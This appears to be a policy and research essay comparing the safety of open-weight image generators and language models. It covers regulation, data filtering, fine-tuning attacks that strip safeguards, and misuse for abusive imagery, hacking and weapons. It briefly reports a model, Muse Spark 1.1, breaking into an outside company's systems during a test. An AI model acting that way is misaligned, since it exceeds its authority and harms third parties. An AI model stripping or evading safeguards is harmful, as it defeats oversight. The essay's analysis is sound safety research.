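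The exception does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it, including with hostile attempts to misuse it, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, so there has been little time for results.

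Few small groups can train a model above the threshold, which partly answers the objection that safety rules burden small developers. But training computation is a poor measure of danger from image generators, since a model small enough to run on a home computer can make abusive pictures. A law like Arkansas's applies to small developers too, and a university group might decide not to publish a useful model because it can't tell what a court would consider reasonable.

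### Free expression

Laws on tools and developers can also restrict lawful speech. A generator needs much the same abilities to make a consensual nude picture as a non-consensual one, and Kamachee and colleagues expect some jurisdictions to protect consensual pictures. If a developer removes those abilities, adults who want them for lawful purposes lose them too.

Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns both the apps and xAI's conduct but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. The EU's ban is less open to this objection because it applies only where consent is absent. But a model running on someone's own computer cannot check whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a cautious developer may still remove more capabilities than the law requires.

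### Government review of powerful models

The United States government runs a voluntary safety review for advanced AI models but has published little about it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the review "apparently excludes open weight models". He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a trade group for small technology companies, which feared restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. No known official document confirms the exclusion.

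MacCarthy agrees with the campaign that a general ban on open-weight models would be a mistake, but he sees no reason to exempt them from review. Meta's closed-weight model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of that model's successor, and MacCarthy argues that publishing them should not exempt the new model from the same checks.

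Defenders of the exemption reply that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because people can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed-weight models too, for instance by fine-tuning them. This is true, but the company behind a closed-weight model can still monitor its customers. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, then use the result to decide whether the release adds too much marginal risk. The ease of tampering is therefore a reason to review the model before release, while the decision can still change.

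The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 showed that review before release is also practical, although neither government had any evident power to make a Chinese company wait.

MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail. He argues that users would have to get the weights from a hosting site or run them on rented computers, and that US law can reach the companies that provide either service. How well this would work depends on the model's size. Most people would need rented hardware to run a language model as large as Inkling, and cloud companies could refuse to provide it. Many image generators run on a home computer, so anyone who already has the weights can use them without a hosting site or a cloud company.

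A US ban also wouldn't bind hosting sites and cloud companies in other countries. MacCarthy proposes cooperating with other governments, especially China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online fraud. He suggests requiring all models, foreign and American, to comply with safety rules to gain access to the US market. That would give companies with American customers a reason to submit to review, but it would have less influence on a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the United States.

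## Where lessons from one kind of model fail for the other

Laws and release policies often treat open-weight models as a single category, and so does some of the research. Casper and colleagues discuss text, image and video models within one framework, because anyone can alter the weights of all three, nobody can recall them, and no company can watch how people use them. Those are good reasons to compare them. But some conclusions depend on what a model produces, and these may not carry over. Five inferences need checking:

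1. Filtering made one image generator unattractive to abusers, so it will do the same for language models.
2. Friction deters most image abuse, so it will deter people who want to build weapons.
3. Open image generators have caused widespread harm, so open language models will cause harm on a similar scale.
4. A safeguard built into the weights is enough, because users cannot get from a model what it never learned.
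5. The same kind of test can certify both kinds of model.

### Removing a visual concept and removing technical knowledge

Stability AI's next major generator after Stable Diffusion 2 adds slightly to the evidence from versions 1 and 2 that filtering put abusers off. The company seems to have gone back to training on sexual images for this generator, released in July 2023, and Kamachee and colleagues found that sexual use rose again. They counted 0.69 sexual models for every ordinary one, compared with 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for version 1. Searches for sexual images returned at least 300,000 results for the new generator and 128 for version 2. Because sexual use fell with the filter and rose after its apparent removal, the pattern is less likely to be a coincidence. But Stability AI's report on the new generator doesn't describe the sexual content in its training data, and Kamachee and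 colleagues note that design changes or users' tastes may also have played a part.

How far results from filtered image generators apply to language models depends on what the filter removes. Nudity looks similar across many pictures, whereas a laboratory technique depends on exact facts from a few documents. A visual concept is also easy to put back. Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned an existing generator on 200 pictures of a cartoon character it had never seen, and 87 of 100 attempts then showed the character wearing glasses. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues did not catch up with the unfiltered one even after long fine-tuning. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest that the effects of filtering could last longer in a language model than in an image generator.

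Models can also fill gaps in their training data. An image generator does this by combining familiar things in one picture, whereas a language model has to reason from what it knows to what it doesn't. Thinking Machines suggests that this reasoning is difficult in biology, because much of the knowledge consists of experimental findings that a model learns from particular documents. Similarly, a cook who understands chemistry can work out that lemon juice will curdle milk, but not how many weeks a particular cheese should ripen, which someone has to find out by trying.

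The company concedes that a capable model might still infer what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, and they leave open whether a dangerous ability could emerge this way from text that passed a filter. Reasoning can probably make up for the most missing knowledge in hacking, where the model can examine the program it is attacking and much of the skill is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering out a whole scientific field can give durable protection, while filtering out narrow topics or bad attitudes does not seem to.

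A filter's effects can also be harder to notice in a language model than in an image model. Users abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because they could see that it didn't draw what they wanted, but a novice who asks a filtered language model about a laboratory technique may get a confident wrong answer and not notice. Such a model could remain popular with would-be attackers and still protect the public, so its developer could learn little from usage counts like those that made Stable Diffusion 2 look like a success.

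Researchers also apply findings from language models to image generators. Kamachee and colleagues cite O'Brien and colleagues' language-model results to support their claim that removing sexual images substantially raises the barrier to misuse. The claim is plausible, but those results are weak support for it. When Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered generators on lawful pictures of children, getting a picture of a child with glasses took at most one more attempt than with the unfiltered generators. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how filtering affects image generators' resistance to fine-tuning.

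Filtering training data can limit what both image and language models do as released, so much of the lesson about filtering applies to both. How long the limit lasts has to be established separately for each kind of model, and it can't be inferred for language models from the history of Stable Diffusion.

### Casual offenders and determined ones

The argument for using friction to reduce image abuse relies on research into online piracy and on the fact that many offenders are teenagers with little skill. Kamachee and colleagues do not apply this argument to weapons, and there are good reasons not to.

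The same image generator can attract both impulsive teenagers and committed offenders, and a safeguard that works well on the first group may do almost nothing to stop the second. Creţu and colleagues argue that developers should treat people who seek child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as highly motivated. These offenders already break the law and use sophisticated methods to obtain and share material, and they may pool their resources to lower the cost. Even if a generator took days to produce a result, they might consider that less risky than obtaining recordings of real abuse.

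Suppose 90 casual users each make 2 abusive pictures a month and 10 committed users each make 60, for a total of 780. An obstacle that stops every casual user deters 90% of the offenders but prevents only 180 pictures, or 23%. If each casual user would have targeted a different classmate, the obstacle also spares 90 people. A developer could call this a great or modest success depending on whether it counts offenders, pictures or victims, but each person who gives up reduces the total by any of these measures.

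By contrast, nearly all the expected harm from a weapon that could kill thousands comes from the few people capable of succeeding, who are also the most likely to get past an obstacle.

Making misuse harder can still help against weapons, but only if it stops or delays capable people. Developers should therefore measure how much time, money and skill an expert needs to get past a safeguard, not how many casual users it deters. It is also reasonable to hope that an attacker who has to hire a specialist or collect many documents will attract attention and give the police more chances to intervene, though studies of film piracy do not support this.

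### Harm that is complete at output and harm that needs more work

Lessons from one kind of model have applied well to closely related kinds. Kamachee and colleagues treat the abuse of image generators since 2022 as a precedent for video generators, and the sharp rise in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 supports this view. The precedent held because the offenders, their victims and the ways people alter and share models stayed the same. Abuse videos, like abuse images, also cause harm as soon as they are made, though sharing them makes the harm worse.

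Casper and colleagues extend the comparison to language models. As evidence that people adapt open-weight models for harmful purposes, they point out that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. They also cite language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and thousands more altered to disable their safeguards. This part of the inference holds, because people strip safeguards from language models and share the results, as they do with image generators.

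The harm will not necessarily be on a similar scale, because that depends on what still has to happen after the model produces its output.

| | Abusive image | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model provides | The harmful picture itself | Working code, or an agent that carries out the attack | Advice |
| What the attacker still needs | Nothing | A reachable target with a flaw that nobody has repaired | Materials, equipment, practical skill and time |
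| What can still prevent or limit harm | Removal, which only slows the spread | Repairs, detection and backups | Suppliers' checks, failed experiments and public health measures |

Cyberattacks fall in between. They need no laboratory, and an agent can repeat the same attack on many targets, so the number of incidents could grow quickly, as it did with images. Thinking Machines uses hacking as its main example of the risk from open weights. It cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Mythos Preview is closed-weight, but by December the UK AI Security Institute had found that an open-weight model performed about as well as a later model in the same series as Mythos Preview.

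The potential victims of hacking, unlike those of image abuse, can use the same ability to protect themselves. A company can have a model search its software for flaws and repair them before anyone attacks, but a student can do little to make her photographs safe. Thinking Machines considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. The British reports from autumn 2026 are consistent with either answer, since they describe faster and cheaper attacks but good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

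The record of image abuse is no guide to how much harm language models could do by helping people make biological weapons. In the 2025 trial, novices with language models did no better on the central laboratory tasks than novices without them, which suggests less harm than we would expect from image abuse. But one successful attack could do more damage than we would expect on that basis. The record is more relevant to text that causes harm as soon as someone reads it, such as a threat or a cruel rumour about a classmate.

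### What users can supply themselves

People who download a model may still be able to use a capability that its developer kept out of the weights. Image and language models both accept more than a short prompt, so users can supply some of what is missing.

Users can give an image generator reference pictures, so a generator that has never seen a particular potter's mugs can draw them from a photograph. This matters a great deal for AI-generated intimate imagery, because filtering the training data cannot protect victims who were never in it. Kamachee and colleagues report that people misused the picture-editing feature of Grok, a closed-weight service, on a large scale from late December 2025. The feature needed no prior information about the victims, and at the peak it produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

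Creţu and colleagues tested a related technique that fine-tunes a generator on a few photographs of one person. Filtering did not significantly change how confident raters were that the resulting pictures showed that person. The test had only five raters. It is also indirect evidence about pictures that users supply as input, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

A reference picture also gives a generator information only about what it shows. A generator trained without any pictures of bicycles might copy one from a photograph but be unable to show how a rider sits on it. Removing sexual images from the training data can therefore still help when the user supplies the victim's likeness. The tests of FLUX.2 included prompts with pictures, and the filtered and fine-tuned models failed far less often than their competitors, at least before anyone altered them.

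Documents can also supply a language model with knowledge it lacks, as the tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed. But in those tests, the researchers had already found the right paper for the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than non-experts at finding technical answers online. A model without knowledge of a subject may likewise search badly, although they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

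Material that users supply to a model probably weakens safeguards against intimate imagery more than safeguards against weapons. Anyone can quickly find a photograph of a classmate, but an attacker may lack the expertise to find every document needed for a difficult technical project and notice which ones are wrong. This difference will shrink as AI agents get better at research.

The fourth inference fails for both kinds of model. A safeguard in the weights makes attackers find the missing part themselves, so the harder that part is to find, the more protection the safeguard gives.

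A model with dangerous knowledge filtered out can still use that knowledge when a document supplies it. This weakness can be useful for a hosted service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect such a model to a library of restricted documents only when a trusted user needs it. A hospital researcher would get expert help, and everyone else would get a model without that knowledge. With open weights, no company controls which documents people give the model.

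### Recognising a bad image and judging advice

Testing a model by asking for harmful output, counting the failures and publishing the results raises different problems for image and language models. In many countries, testers cannot legally generate the worst images. They can usually produce a language model's dangerous answers in private, but publishing those answers could spread the danger. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents that their filter had removed, even though the subject was only a fairly harmless proxy for a dangerous one. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the results for either kind of model.

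Pictures are also much easier to score than laboratory advice, because a failed picture usually looks wrong. Creţu and colleagues paid people $12 an hour to say whether pictures showed a child wearing glasses, which comes to ten cents per judgement if each takes half a minute. Bad laboratory advice can look exactly like good advice to anyone who hasn't tried it, so checking it takes an expert or an actual experiment. The 2025 trial of novices cost $1.9 million.

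But pictures can be hard to judge. The raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child with glasses. Creţu and colleagues think it may be impossible to decide in every case whether a picture counts as CSAM. They suggest that developers aim to prevent pictures that offenders would find useful. A picture's usefulness to offenders may depend on the child's apparent age, the likeness to a particular victim or the picture's realism, but researchers know little about what offenders want from generated images.

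Testers of language models have a similar problem, because advice that is useless to a novice may be what a trained biologist needs. Testers of either kind of model have to decide whose misuse they are measuring before they can say what counts as a failure.

Part of the procedure transfers because testers can alter either kind of model before testing it, but each kind would still need its own proxies, judges and standard for passing. Casper and colleagues recommend such testing for open-weight models in general. They examined the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight model families, chosen in October 2025, and found a test of this kind only for gpt-oss. For six of the ten language-model families, the documentation mentioned filtering or otherwise curating data for safety, compared with two of the six families of image and video generators.

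### Models that produce both text and images

Some models released in 2026 produce both text and pictures, so their developers face both sets of problems. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) describes two downloadable examples. The first has 8.2 billion parameters for understanding text and pictures and the same number for making pictures. The second has 30 billion for understanding and 8.2 billion for making pictures. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) cites two other designs from April, LLaDA2.0-Uni and Tuna-2. Inkling is a halfway case because it accepts pictures but produces only text.

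SenseNova-U1 divides a picture into 32-by-32-pixel squares and treats each square as a token, so words and pictures form a single sequence. Text and finished pictures go through the understanding parameters, while an unfinished picture, which starts as noise, goes through the image-making parameters. At every layer, information can flow from the text and any earlier pictures to the unfinished picture, but not from the unfinished picture to the text. The developers trained the understanding part first, then froze it while training the image-making part, and finally trained both together.

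This design complicates filtering. If a developer removed a subject only from the image-making data, the understanding part could still learn about it from its own data and pass some of that knowledge to the image-making part. *SenseNova-U1* lists "content and safety filtering" among the steps for the understanding part's pretraining data. For the image-making data, it lists low-level filtering, removal of duplicates, captioning and quality filtering. The developers may have removed sexual images during one of these steps, but readers cannot tell. This matters because about 27% of the text-to-image data is in the category "People".

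It is uncertain how much the understanding part of a model could make up for pictures missing from the training data. When Creţu and colleagues tested an older generator, detailed descriptions were not enough to make it produce the unfamiliar cartoon character. A model with a much better grasp of language might do better, so a developer who relies on filtering would have to test that.

Models that produce both text and pictures could also help with harmful projects in new ways. SenseNova-U1 can produce illustrated guides and diagrams with long passages of text inside the picture, so a safety test that checks only the written answer would miss instructions in the image. Accurate illustrations might also give novices some of the help they got from YouTube in the 2025 trial, although inaccurate ones would cause more mistakes.

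When a model handles both images and language, classifying its risks by kind of harm is more useful than classifying them by kind of model. The developer needs image tests for intimate imagery, language tests for weapons and hacking, and further tests for tasks that combine images and language, because a good result on one gives no assurance about the others.

Because SenseNova-U1's image-making parameters are separate, its developer has the unusual option of deleting them. This should leave a working language model, since the text never draws on an unfinished picture. A short round of fine-tuning could not restore the deleted part, which learned from about 1.4 trillion tokens before joint training began, more than 4,000 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

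In a model with a language half and an image half, the image half cannot work alone because it relies on the language half for every picture. A developer worried about abusive images could therefore publish only the language half, but one worried about dangerous knowledge could not publish only the image half. Withholding the image half would achieve little if people could already download another image generator that does the same things.
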